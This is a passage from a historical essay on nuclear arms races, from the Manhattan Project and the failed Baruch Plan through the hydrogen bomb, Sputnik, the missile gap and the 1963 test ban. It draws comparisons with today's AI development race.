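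He also asked why others had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use what they made.

Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Few colleagues can have known his reasons. Security officers had compiled a false dossier accusing him of spying, and they insisted that he keep his reasons to himself. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Secrecy at Los Alamos prevented the kind of fire alarm Yudkowsky described.

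### The warnings about a race

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had helped to explain fission, used to talk to Rotblat about a nuclear arms race between East and West. He thought that because other countries could work out the physics for themselves, secrecy would gain little time and create much suspicion. To prevent a race, he wanted the United States and Britain to tell Stalin about the project before the bomb was ready, while the three countries were still allies, and to open talks on controlling it. Bohr put this to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. In September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to have inquiries made about Bohr, in case he leaked anything to the Russians.

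In June 1945, the Franck Report, by a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago chaired by James Franck, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any later agreement would need. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before observers from many countries. Four senior physicists advising the government, including Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The report also predicted that the arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

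Bohr and the Franck group asked leaders for something harder than Einstein or the MAUD Committee had. Leaders could act on the earlier warnings by starting small, and they could stop at any time. To act on the later ones, they had to give up an advantage they already held, or would soon hold, in return for a benefit that depended on what Stalin did.

### What Stalin knew

Stalin had known about the bomb for years. Soviet agents in London passed on the MAUD Committee's findings in the autumn of 1941. The following spring the physicist Georgy Flerov, then in the Soviet air force, wrote to Stalin that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, which he took as a sign of a secret programme. Frisch and Peierls had asked for secrecy so that no rumour would start a German scientist thinking about a bomb, but the secrecy aroused Flerov's suspicion.

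In *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), dated 28 September, the Soviet State Defense Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium and to report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. This was almost three years before Hiroshima, but the effort stayed small while the war absorbed the country's resources.

The Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the attack, Stalin signed an order of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) putting Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge of a Special Committee to build the bomb. The order covered uranium mines in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and barred outsiders from interfering with the programme or demanding information about it. It also put Beria in charge of the spies gathering information on atomic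 bombs. A history published by the Wilson Center describes the Special Committee's authority as practically unlimited.

Stalin therefore already knew that a bomb was possible. In August 1945 he learned that it worked, that the Americans had it and that they would use it. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* quotes a second-hand account in which Stalin tells his officials that Hiroshima has destroyed the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb will remove a great danger. According to *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*, however, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, attached relatively little importance to atomic bombs for fighting a full-scale war. If that is right, they mainly feared the leverage that an American monopoly would give Washington in every dispute.

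### Why the plans for control failed

The most ambitious attempt at restraint came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal. They argued that inspectors alone could not police national atomic industries, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. States could keep harmless activities, such as research with small reactors. Anyone who then found a government mining uranium on its own would know it was cheating, without having to guess its purpose. In Jervis's terms, the plan would have made offensive and defensive measures distinguishable. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the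 others would have warning and still have plants on theirs.

President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto it. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was running. On 19 June 1946 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, and controls would follow.

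Each side's plan left the other to take the risk of holding back alone. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Baruch's would have required the Soviets to open a closed country to foreigners and stop short of a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Both governments continued their weapons programs during the talks. Two days after Gromyko spoke, the Soviet government assigned a new design bureau to produce equivalents of the two American bomb types, according to the archive's summary of the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946). In July the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

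The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. Papers published by the United Nations show that the commission's six permanent members were still reporting on their consultations in October 1949, after the Soviet test. Some American scientists thought their own government was partly to blame. In the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), a committee at the Brookhaven laboratory criticised the government for offering its proposals on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, though the committee still considered the Acheson–Lilienthal plan sound.

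A more flexible offer might have kept the talks alive, but there is little sign that it would have stopped the Soviet programme, which had already been a crash effort for ten months when Baruch first spoke. Bohr's timing was better, because his approach would have reached Stalin before Hiroshima, when the Soviet effort was still small. Nobody can say whether Stalin would have accepted, and he would have had good reason to accept and keep working in secret.

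### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years sooner than American intelligence had thought probable. Several American scientists and officials called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "super". An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat light nuclei until they fuse. Designers can make a hydrogen bomb's explosion larger by adding more fuel.

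The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, what to do. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October with one member absent, and none of those present would endorse a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It would probably be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and the only way to be sure a design worked was to build and explode it.

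The committee split over what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the super. They wrote that the super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that its dangers outweighed any military advantage. They did not assume that the Soviets would make the same commitment. They argued that an American effort to build the super would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used such a weapon, the United States could inflict comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs.

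The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they made an American commitment not to develop it depend on the Soviet response. They wanted the president to invite all countries to join such a pledge. Even without inspectors, they thought, other countries would very probably be able to detect a test, and the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs. Detection was plausible, because American aircraft had just picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet atomic test.

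In the terms of the payoff tables above, both groups were saying that the United States would lose little by holding back alone. Fermi and Rabi added a way to raise each side's confidence in the other. Although the committee opposed the hydrogen bomb, it responded to the Soviet test by asking for more atomic bombs. The same report recommended studies of a larger output of bomb material, more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and new reactors for several military purposes.

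Truman decided against them on 31 January 1950. Acheson, his Secretary of State, had said that he could not see how to persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. At the decisive meeting, which lasted about seven minutes, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. His advisers said yes, and he replied that in that case there was no choice. He did not ask whether the Russians would build it if the Americans held back, or whether it would matter much if they did, though his scientific advisers had addressed both questions three months earlier. Unlike the British officers who wrote about Persian railways in 1903, Truman had been given the option of mutual restraint in writing.

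The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, with a force of about 10 megatons, equal to 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union followed on 12 August 1953 with a bomb that used some fusion fuel and yielded about 0.4 megatons. It tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb, of about 1.6 megatons, in November 1955. The builders did not fully understand these weapons. According to minutes of the General Advisory Committee, one American test in 1954 yielded 14 megatons when the expected range was 2 to 8, and there were very serious problems with the fallout.

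In his memoirs, Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, agreed with Acheson that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet Union. Stalin and Beria, he wrote, would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet physicists were already studying the hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision. The majority had also expected no Soviet restraint, but they had argued that the United States could safely wait, and the test results support them for the first few years. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was slightly less powerful than the largest ordinary atomic bomb the Americans had tested, in November 1952. In 1953 the Americans also had about ten times as many warheads as the Soviets.

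The American figures below come from the government's declassified count, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | about 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | about 200 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | about 650 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | about 1,600 |

American warheads outnumbered Soviet ones by 60 to 1 in 1950 and by about 12 to 1 in 1960, but the gap grew from about 300 warheads to about 17,000. This growth fits poorly with models in which a country with a comfortable lead can relax. Part of the explanation is that new weapons took years to produce. The US government approved new factories for bomb material after the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950, and their output filled the stockpile later in the decade, just as the missile build-ups that followed 1957 were beginning.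 The armed services also competed with one another for weapons, which the models leave out.

### Would the race have happened without the warnings?

Some country would probably have built the bomb sooner or later. James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron, came to this conclusion in the spring of 1941 and began taking sleeping pills, which he never gave up. In an interview quoted by the legal scholar Tallarita (2026) in *Why would anyone build it?*, he said he had realised that a bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable", because other countries would soon have the same ideas.

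The warnings probably brought the race forward by several years and made the United States the first to have an atomic bomb, but they did not create the rivalry that followed. Without the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the MAUD report, the United States might well have had no bomb by August 1945, and a peacetime Congress would have been slower to spend some $2 billion on an unproven weapon. The Soviet programme would also have been slower, because the British findings helped to start it, the bombing of Hiroshima turned it into a crash programme, and its first bomb closely followed an American design that spies had supplied.

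A country could also want the bomb without having an enemy. Britain, an American ally, decided in January 1947 to build its own after Congress had cut off nearly all atomic cooperation, and tested it in 1952. Tallarita notes that nuclear weapons became a marker of national power, which would be a reason to want them even if every threat were removed.

Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence, and so a heavy responsibility. Scientists did influence the start of the project. But Bohr, Franck's group and the General Advisory Committee could not get governments to stop, even though they were as eminent as the scientists who had urged building the bomb.

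### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

By 2026 comparisons between AI and the bomb were common in official speeches and in proposals for an AI Manhattan Project, and critics had begun to argue that they were misleading. The political scientist Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts one parallel. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a nuclear weapon does its damage at once, when its owner orders it, while much of the harm from a released model would come later, from other people misusing it. She wants the US government to have more time to deal with such threats. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) had earlier argued that once a developer openly releases a model, little can stop it spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards.

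The economic historian Adam Tooze objects to the analogy on different grounds. Tooze (2026) argues in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* that "political economy" separates AI from the Manhattan Project, because private fortunes, risky debt and financial engineering drive AI. He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A Chinese version of his argument in Caixin stresses that AI grew out of the private sector and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. A commentary in the South China Morning Post likewise argues that the government owned the bomb project but is now a "mere tenant" of technology companies.

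Tallarita replies that AI developers give the same reasons as the bomb's makers, even if their institutions differ. Both say that the discovery is inevitable and that the enemy will build it if they don't. He also thinks that people who understand such a danger, himself included, often cannot quite believe in it. Rotblat's account supports the comparison. Los Alamos had no shareholders, but curiosity and careers kept scientists there after the German threat had gone.

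Tooze's point still matters for efforts to slow AI down. In 1945 Truman could have ordered Los Alamos closed. A president who wanted to halt AI development would have to confront some of the country's most valuable companies and their investors, even if there were no foreign rival. However, a government can impose rules on all the rival companies in its country at once, while no authority could do the same to Truman and Stalin.

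Another difference is that leaders in the 1940s feared the bomb in someone else's hands and did not expect their own bombs to harm them. The closest they came to a hazard of that kind was in 1942, when Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the atmosphere would not burn, so Compton never had to act on that view.

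## What did the Sputnik alarm produce?

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Unlike the race for the atomic bomb, which began in secret, the alarm over Sputnik was public from the start. For the next four years many Americans believed that the Soviets were pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. They were wrong, but their belief helped to secure funding for schools, laboratories, spy satellites and a huge missile force. Politicians still use the term "Sputnik moment" for a rival's unexpected technical success, lately in AI.

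### What the satellite proved

Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and did little except send out a radio signal. The rocket that launched it mattered more, because it was a version of the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that the Soviet Union had announced in August 1957. An ICBM can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour, and nobody then had a defence against one.

In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1957) conceded that Sputnik proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets. But a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit may still be unable to hit a city, and he pointed out that without knowing the missiles' accuracy, "you know nothing at all about their usefulness in warfare". One launch also didn't show how many missiles the Soviets had or could build.

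The rocket made a poor weapon. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories and documents, describes it as unwieldy and dependent on massive infrastructure. Its super-cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational base and put its effort into smaller successors.

### How the alarm spread

According to NASA, the furor took several days to build as commentators worked out what the launch meant for national security. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, demanded a special session of Congress. American Heritage recounts that Eisenhower refused and also declined to give a televised speech, for fear of seeming alarmist. He held a news conference instead and told hostile reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota".

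President Eisenhower's attempts to reassure the public did not work. On 3 November the Soviets launched a much heavier satellite with a dog aboard, and in December the first American attempt failed when the rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on the country's defences. Democrats could now attack Eisenhower, a popular former general, as weak, and the armed services, which were developing competing missiles, had a reason to ask for more money.

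### The Gaither Report

The most influential statement of the alarm came from a panel that Eisenhower's government had set up six months before Sputnik. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the National Security Council asked for studies of fallout shelters in April 1957. The panel, led by H. Rowan Gaither, widened its task to cover nuclear defence as a whole. It reported on 7 November, when the country was already frightened.

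Congress later printed the text in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976). The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs, and that the American bomber force would be almost completely vulnerable to them. It thought Soviet military spending might be double American spending within a decade. It also said it had found no evidence to refute the conclusion that Soviet intentions were expansionist. This treated the conclusion as true unless disproved, even though fear could also explain the Soviet build-up.

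The panel gave the highest priority to measures costing $19 billion over five years, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. It wanted enough bombers ready to take off before Soviet weapons could arrive. It also wanted to increase the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and the number of intermediate-range missiles planned for overseas bases from 60 to 240. A further $25 billion would pay for air and missile defences and for fallout shelters for the whole population.

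The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, wrote in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* (1957) that he had already told the Senate almost everything significant in the report about Soviet capabilities. Yet the panel admitted that the United States had "too few solid facts" about those capabilities, and it urged the government to take some risks to get better intelligence.

Eisenhower thanked the panel but resisted most of its programme. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), he said the government must neither panic nor become complacent. He said a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people, but his administration could not. John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State and Allen's brother, thought that if Americans built shelters and their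 allies could not, the United States would have to write off its European allies. He also said the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military power was at its height, so more weapons would not necessarily contain it.

The panel's director, Robert Sprague, gave Eisenhower a warning that was harder to dismiss. After the day's main meeting, he told the president privately that on a recent day relatively few bombers could have taken off within the probable warning time. Eisenhower had ended the meeting by wondering aloud how long its contents would stay secret. The Washington Post published most of the panel's recommendations in December.

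### What Eisenhower could not say

Eisenhower had reasons for calm that he could not share. Since 1956, American U-2 aircraft had been photographing the Soviet Union from heights its fighters could not reach, and in August 1957 they had photographed the ICBM test site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* cites his adviser James Killian, who attributed the president's composure to what he knew. The flights violated Soviet airspace, and publicly admitting to them would probably have ended them.

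Eisenhower also saw an advantage in Sputnik. It had crossed many countries without protest, which set a precedent for American spy satellites. According to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles told him on 8 October that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn", and Eisenhower asked about a reconnaissance satellite. When a reporter asked him the next day whether satellites would matter for surveillance, he said that was a long way off.

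Eisenhower's secret knowledge had limits. The U-2 photographed the test centres but missed most of the places where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. At the height of the controversy, he also stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet complaints and partly in the hope of arms control. He was right that there was no emergency, but releasing every photograph he had would not have proved it.

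### Where the money went

Eisenhower gave way on a good deal in 1958. The sums below are approximate.

| Date | Measure | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1958 | Extra defence funds, largely for missiles, bomber bases and warning systems | $1.3 billion |
| 7 February 1958 | Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), to run advanced military research | $520 million to start |
| 29 July 1958 | Act creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | From $100 million a year at its predecessor to more than $5 billion in the mid-1960s |
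| 2 September 1958 | National Defense Education Act | $1 billion over several years |

The education act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. ARPA later funded the computer network that grew into the internet.

The missile programmes also sped up. According to the Gaither panel, the Navy had planned to have its first submarine-launched Polaris missiles ready in 1963, but the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. In December 1957 the NATO allies agreed in principle to base American intermediate-range missiles in Europe, which led to deployments in Britain, Italy and Turkey.

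### The missile gap

The belief that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, many more ICBMs than the United States became known as the "missile gap". It grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. In 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bison long-range bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They expected some 500 bombers able to reach the United States by the early 1960s. CIA economists then studied the aircraft's tail numbers, which included 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 but not 15 to 19. The factory was building bombers in batches of five, but the Air Force's forecast would have required batches of ten.

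Sputnik let the analysts drop the bomber forecast without giving up their view of Soviet intentions, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. They now thought the Soviets had chosen missiles, and in November 1957 they predicted that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan argues that Air Force Intelligence had replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. The United States expected to have 65 Atlas missiles of its own by 1961.

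The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. But in August a panel of outside experts noticed that the Soviets had carried out only 25 test flights, not the 30 to 40 it had expected. It concluded that they were moving deliberately rather than running a crash programme.

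The next table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers American intelligence expected, along with the Air Force's separate figures. The agencies could not agree in August 1960, so the main figures in that row are the CIA's.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | 400 | about 200 | 700 |
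| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 | 4 | 91 |

The forecast of February 1960 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high for a date less than a year and a half away. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) explains the reasoning behind it. The analysts worked out how many missiles the Soviets would need to threaten American bomber bases, and judged that the Soviets would want a force large enough for deterrence and a pre-emptive attack. They had no photographs of such a force, and were partly describing what they would have built in the Soviets' position.

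Self-interest contributed to the overestimates. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, and its estimates were the highest in most years. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. But the CIA had no missiles to pay for, and its estimates were also far too high, so budgets can explain only part of the error.

Lowering the estimates hurt the administration politically. In January 1960 Allen Dulles faced a long and hostile Senate hearing at which Johnson demanded to know why the government had changed its "yardstick". The previous year, the Secretary of Defense had told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Some senators suspected that the administration was now changing its assumptions to hide the danger.

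The CIA's analysts also had to prove a negative. Roland Inlow, one of the analysts, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. A working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam. The Air Force replied, correctly, that large parts of the country remained unphotographed.

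Eisenhower had let the U-2 flights resume to settle the question, and on 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers as he flew to photograph suspected missile sites. According to a classified CIA history in the same collection, the missile gap controversy led directly to this loss. Fear of missiles that did not exist thus helped to end hopes of an early agreement to ban nuclear tests, which collapsed when Khrushchev walked out of a summit meeting in Paris two weeks after the shootdown.

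Better evidence began to arrive in August 1960, when the first successful mission of Corona, a secret reconnaissance satellite, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September the satellites had covered more than half of the areas where analysts thought missiles were most likely to be. This evidence showed that the United States was ahead in missiles. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the resulting estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, with a formal dissent from the Air Force.

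### Why the build-up continued

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In early 1961, months before the September estimate, he sped up the Polaris programme and the production of Minuteman, a new ICBM that could be stored in an underground silo and launched within minutes. At the end of 1961 the United States had about 60 ICBMs, some 80 or more submarine missiles and well over 1,000 bombers. It kept adding missiles until 1967, when it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles.

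Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, said in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviets planned. In 1961 they had few missiles but could have built many, and Washington had insured itself against that. This is a fair description of a security dilemma, but it is less convincing as a full explanation, because most of the force did not yet exist when the September estimate arrived. The estimate removed the original reason for the programme, but by then the Air Force was asking for thousands of Minutemen, factories were ready to make them, and Kennedy had promised voters military strength.

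In fairness to McNamara, Penkovsky had also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and it passed the American total of ICBMs around 1970. It is uncertain whether it would have built so many without the American example, but the analysts of 1957 may have been more wrong about when the Soviet Union would build a large missile force than about whether it wanted one.

### How it looked from Moscow

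Khrushchev had bluffed because he was weak. He hoped that appearing strong in missiles would deter the United States and win him concessions, especially over Berlin, while he saved money on conventional forces. The bluff helped produce an American force that made his position worse, because a first strike might have destroyed his few ICBMs, which stood in the open and took hours to prepare.

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said publicly that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. He meant to reassure allies and deter Khrushchev from taking risks over Berlin. The speech also showed Soviet leaders that Washington knew they had exaggerated their nuclear strength, and they had reason to worry about what it might do with that knowledge. A month earlier Carl Kaysen, a White House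 aide, had sketched a plan for a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces, though Kennedy did not adopt it. As Jervis argued about the 1950s, recognizing that weapons are vulnerable can increase the temptation to strike.

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba. He planned 40 launchers there. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers at home, so the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of its land-based launchers that could hit the United States.

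Historians disagree about how much the missile balance influenced Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department, considered the American lead the main reason. John Lewis Gaddis put more weight on Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba's revolution and help it spread. Khrushchev gave both reasons in his memoirs, though he put Cuba's defence first, and the United States had sponsored an invasion of the island in 1961. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey, which the NATO decision of December 1957 had made possible. The American build-up that followed Sputnik was one of several causes, and probably a necessary one, because without it he would have had much less to gain.

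### Which dangers were real?

The bombers were vulnerable whether or not there was a missile gap. Keeping some of them ready to take off, building warning radars and putting missiles in submarines made a surprise attack less tempting in either case. Hidden submarines also gave the Soviets less cause to fear that the Americans had to shoot first. The missiles in Turkey were a worse answer because they stood above ground near the Soviet border and took time to fuel, which made them provocative and easy to destroy.

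The Soviet Union was also a serious military threat to Western Europe, though American politicians were arguing mainly about ICBMs it did not have. The estimate that lowered the number of Soviet ICBM launchers to 10 to 25 put the number of medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO countries.

The demand for large numbers of ICBMs rested on a misperception. The congressional foreword to the Gaither Report, written nearly twenty years later, blames the expansion the report recommended for "a dynamic arms competition" in which the chance of superiority acts like a ratchet on both sides. Its claim that the panel entirely neglected arms control is too harsh, since an appendix calls for continuing attempts at a dependable agreement. But that was one sentence in a report whose detailed plans and budgets were all for defence. Congress never appropriated large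 sums for the fallout shelters, the most expensive item, and deterrence did not collapse without them.

The spending on education and science is easier to defend, although fear of the Soviets was an odd reason for it. Supporters of federal aid to schools had failed for years to pass their bills, and putting "defense" in the title of the 1958 act helped them succeed. The country could have funded the fellowships without building the extra missiles, though perhaps not in the political climate of 1958.

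The alarm over Sputnik sped up the development of reconnaissance satellites, which then did the most to correct it. The Air Force had begun work on them before Sputnik, and Eisenhower approved the Corona satellite programme in February 1958, after the launch had made space urgent. The satellites cost a small fraction of what the missiles did. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and missile defences in 1972, each relied on its own satellites to count the other's launchers and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

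## When has alarm between rivals led to restraint?

Between 1958 and 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed several times to limit, stop testing or destroy weapons they could have kept building. They remained enemies throughout, and some of these agreements came soon after a serious scare.

### Cuba and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis began on 16 October 1962, when President Kennedy learned that Khrushchev was building missile launch sites in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade while his military chiefs pressed for air strikes and an invasion. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, American destroyers dropped small charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba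 and secretly agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was fully in control of his own forces, and their messages took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to install the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. This was easy to agree on because neither side had to give up any weapons.

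A ban on nuclear tests was harder to reach, and attempts began well before the crisis. The National Security Archive (2003), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public fear of fallout grew around the world. In late 1958 the three countries stopped testing while they negotiated, without a treaty or inspectors. The pause lasted nearly three years, until September 1961, when Khrushchev resumed testing under pressure from his military and during a crisis over Berlin.

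The negotiators could not agree about underground tests, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites, at first about 20 times a year and later 8 to 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider as few as 5. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3, and eventually none. He regarded inspectors as spies and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

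Tests in the atmosphere were easier to police because other countries could detect them from a distance. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only those tests, and Moscow refused. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators in Moscow then settled the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*).

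Khrushchev rejected this kind of treaty before the Cuban crisis and accepted it afterwards, so the crisis looks like the cause. Kimball and Boese write that the crisis left both governments eager to ease tensions. According to *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia entry on Soviet policy, Khrushchev's government was sobered enough to remind the Chinese Communists in 1963 that "the atomic bomb does not respect the class principle".

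But other things had also changed. The nuclear powers had carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, so the superpowers had less to lose by moving their testing underground. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate it. Kennedy hoped that a treaty would hold back the Chinese bomb, and he had Harriman sound out Khrushchev about joint action against it, without success. The two rivals were cooperating partly to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

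Even in the months after the Cuban missile crisis, the test ban talks failed again over the number of inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil. Fear after the crisis probably made both leaders readier to compromise, but they also needed a treaty that each side could verify from its own territory.

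The treaty cut fallout sharply but did little to slow the arms race. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for further agreements by removing the most visible part of the race. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests cost much more. Both superpowers occasionally broke the treaty when gas from underground explosions drifted across a border. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" under which neither complained publicly about these leaks.

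The same fright also sped up the arms race. A Soviet deputy foreign minister told an American counterpart that his country would never again be caught in such a weak position, and Soviet missile production climbed steeply over the next few years, though some of the programmes were older than the crisis. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Cuba as a precedent for a state risking nuclear war. They think a state might do so again to deny a rival a decisive strategic advantage. Kennedy ran that risk even though the missiles in Cuba would not have given the Soviet Union anything like such an advantage, which makes their worry more plausible.

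A partial measure like the test ban would have looked pointless in 1946, when the American and Soviet governments were discussing the Baruch Plan. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's description of their book, the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that both governments then thought cooperation on the bomb had to be total, because intermediate measures would protect no one. A few hidden bombs might have decided a war. By 1963 both countries had so many bombs that a secret test or two would have made little difference, so it was less dangerous for either to misjudge the other.

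### The treaties of 1972

The superpowers signed their next major agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, without having recently come close to war. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles.

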